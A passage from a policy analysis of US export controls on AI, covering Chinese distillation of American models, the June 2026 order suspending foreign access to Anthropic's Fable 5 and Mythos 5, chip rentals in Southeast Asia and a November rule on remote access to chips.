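China's commerce ministry answered the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times, that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in America. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

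The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the agencies agree, but its reply does not address the fake accounts. An American start-up that trains on a Chinese open model usually has permission from the owner, who published it for others to use. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does not serve China. But breaking those terms is not the same as breaking the law, and distillation itself is not illegal.

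Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the collecting could be intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against actual theft but promised nothing definite.

### How much of the catching up it explains

The same official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The American agencies went further than the official. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work.

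Scale is poor evidence for this, because a few billion well-chosen tokens can improve a model a lot, and a company can collect far more than it uses. The White House had been less impressed by the results in April, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies did not have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

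The size of the gap over time also does not show how much of China's progress came from distillation. SCSP measures the gap with an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead was about 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out, and about 9 points that November. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. The agencies say Chinese companies were distilling American models throughout the period from January to November. If distillation explained nearly all of China's progress, the gap should not have tripled in those months unless American labs were improving unusually fast. SCSP warns that the scores cannot separate China's own progress from what it copied.

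Kimi K3's performance is hard to explain by copying alone. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. K3 also ranked above Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. But K3's developers could have used Fable 5's answers as a starting point and improved on them, so Angelopoulos and the agencies may both be right.

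Distillation may matter less for hacking, because models become good at long tasks largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects labs to need their own reinforcement learning even if they also distil. Consistent with this, Moonshot attributed Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability partly to the company's own reinforcement learning. Moonshot said this two months after the advisory, when it had good reason to play down copying, though it had little to gain from volunteering that its own training had produced a dangerous skill.

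Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute narrow the gap, perhaps severalfold, but not close it. If distillation cut the compute needed in the earlier training example by a factor of three to five, the number of Huawei 910C chips required would fall from 495,000 to between about 100,000 and 165,000. That is still a lot of chips, but a few big companies could together own that many.

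Chip controls still matter even if labs use distillation. If distillation makes a lab four times as efficient, each of its chips does the work of four, and so does any additional chip Nvidia sells it. But distillation does undermine the hope of keeping China below the amount of compute it needs to build one dangerous model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two forms of the same model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a smaller group of customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Accounts of the reason differ. Semafor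 reported fears that a China-linked group had gained access, while others cited a weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned China.

The model's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and customers sent it questions over the internet. But export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to a French colleague in the same room, the law can treat that as an export to France, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The June order seems to have extended this idea to AI, so that letting a foreigner use the model counted as handing over controlled technology, even if the person and the server were both in the United States.

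Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, thinks it is debatable whether the law supports this. The comparison with a design is strained. The French colleague may be able to build the machine after seeing the drawing, but someone who asks Claude to fix a program gets a fixed program, not the means to build Claude. Distillation makes the comparison a little better, because a customer who collects enough answers can transfer some of the model's ability to another model.

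Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept older models available. An account does not show its owner's nationality, and many people use Claude through another company's product without an account of their own. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of them had helped create the models. Reddie, a professor at Berkeley, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

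The government began to relent two weeks later. In a letter that Semafor reported on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He mentioned deemed exports, which suggests that his department did regard using the model as an export. Access to both models returned on 1 July.

Chris McGuire, who favours tighter chip controls, objected that America's allies had lost the model while chips could still go to China. By the time of the order, the Commerce Department had approved licences for nearly 880,000 of these chips. His objection is hard to answer as a complaint about priorities. For nineteen days a British bank could not use Fable 5 to check its own software, while Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 chips that it could use for years.

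The government could reply that the two decisions dealt with different dangers. A fault in a model's safeguards is urgent and can be fixed in weeks, so a short interruption may be sensible whatever one thinks about chip exports. Blocking all foreigners also had some effect on China, even though Anthropic did not sell there, because transfer stations often work through accounts in other countries. But a hacker with a stolen American identity would have looked American, and Chinese labs kept the answers they had already saved.

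Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, worries more about what foreign customers learned from the episode. They can build on an American model that Washington may switch off at any time, or on a weaker model, often a Chinese open one, that it can't. This is Jensen Huang's argument about chips applied to models. The reversals over the H20 had given Chinese companies the same reason to be wary of Nvidia.

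### Chips rented abroad

Renting may be the largest source of compute for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, roughly five times as many chips as the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly prepared to let in. If the rented chips were all connected, they would finish the training run in the earlier example in between five and six weeks, but they belong to many owners in several countries.

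A Chinese company could rent these chips because the export rules covered shipments of hardware but not remote use. Nvidia would sell its processors to a data centre in Malaysia, where they stayed, and an engineer would log in from Beijing. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, complained that this let China "access our tech through the cloud". Under these rules, a Chinese company could train its own model on ten thousand American chips without receiving an American export, whereas the June order treated a Canadian's use of Fable 5 as one.

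Renting gives the United States more control than selling in one respect, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant, while nobody in America can switch off an H200 in Shanghai. Huang's suggestion in October that he would stop supplying customers who built unsafe AI would work better if the chips were rented rather than sold. But the advantage lasts only as long as the tenant needs the chips. Once a lab has trained its model, it can copy the weights to China in a few hours and run them there.

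### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

One company in this business, Singapore-based Megaspeed, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports. Bot Mutiny's *Jensen Huang Resigns From Nvidia; 8-K Gives No Reason* (2026) reports that Nvidia's filing gave no reason for his departure. Megaspeed rejected the allegations about the executive's ties to Chinese intelligence and about illegal business, and said she had left in 2025, according to the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026).

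For chip policy, the important question is how long officials knew about Megaspeed before they acted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports the chronology that the Commerce and Justice departments gave in response. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it would not sell to. By that account, Megaspeed lost its supplier about seventeen months before Washington acted on chip rentals in general.

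### The November rule

The Commerce Department released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule does not forbid renting.

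Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main terms:

- The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, added up across all the chips that serve such customers in one data centre or in several that work together.
- The rule still applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips, and if someone has built the chips into a foreign product.
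- Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exception for companies with American headquarters.

An H200 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Blackwell chips count for more than 21,000 each, which puts the limit under 600. Training a model like Mythos Preview on 760 H200s would take about 140 years, on the assumptions of the earlier example. A lab can't get around the limit by renting 760 at each of many sites and connecting them, because connected sites count as one.

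The limit does much less to stop a lab from running a model it already has. By the earlier estimate, 760 H200s could run about 900 copies of a model like Mythos Preview. Because the copies do not have to communicate with each other, a hacking group could run about 9,000 by renting just under the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres. The rule is therefore well suited to delaying the first Chinese model of a given kind, but it would do little to limit the number of attacks afterwards.

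Its success depends on whether data centre operators know who their customers are. The companies that allegedly reached Claude through transfer stations could presumably also find intermediaries to rent chips. But renting hundreds of thousands of chips for months is harder to hide than asking 26 questions a day, because the bill alone would attract attention.

Lawyers may also dispute the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster describes as contestable. That status matters to any data centre that thought it was obeying the law. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the department could still change the terms. The same rule formally removed most of the Biden administration's worldwide chip limits, along with the export category for AI model weights. That was the only category officials had written specifically for models, and the government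 gave it up five months after using export controls to block a model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes rules like this one, but it said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau had been publicly at odds with the Treasury over Megaspeed, and may have included that statement to show whose idea the rule was.

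The House had already passed a bill by Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. A later administration would find it harder to undo a law than a rule the Commerce Department can rewrite. The Senate bills deal with other gaps. They cover reviewing chip licences, tracking chips and pressing allies to match American controls.

Later in November Bessent said that Nvidia's exports needed no further restrictions, so the administration apparently did not intend the rule as a move against licensed sales to China. The rule may increase Chinese demand for licensed chips. A Chinese lab that loses access to the chips it rents in Malaysia will want H200s at home, where Beijing has been restricting them to protect Huawei. If Washington refuses most of the new licences, Beijing will have to let in more American chips or accept less compute for its labs.
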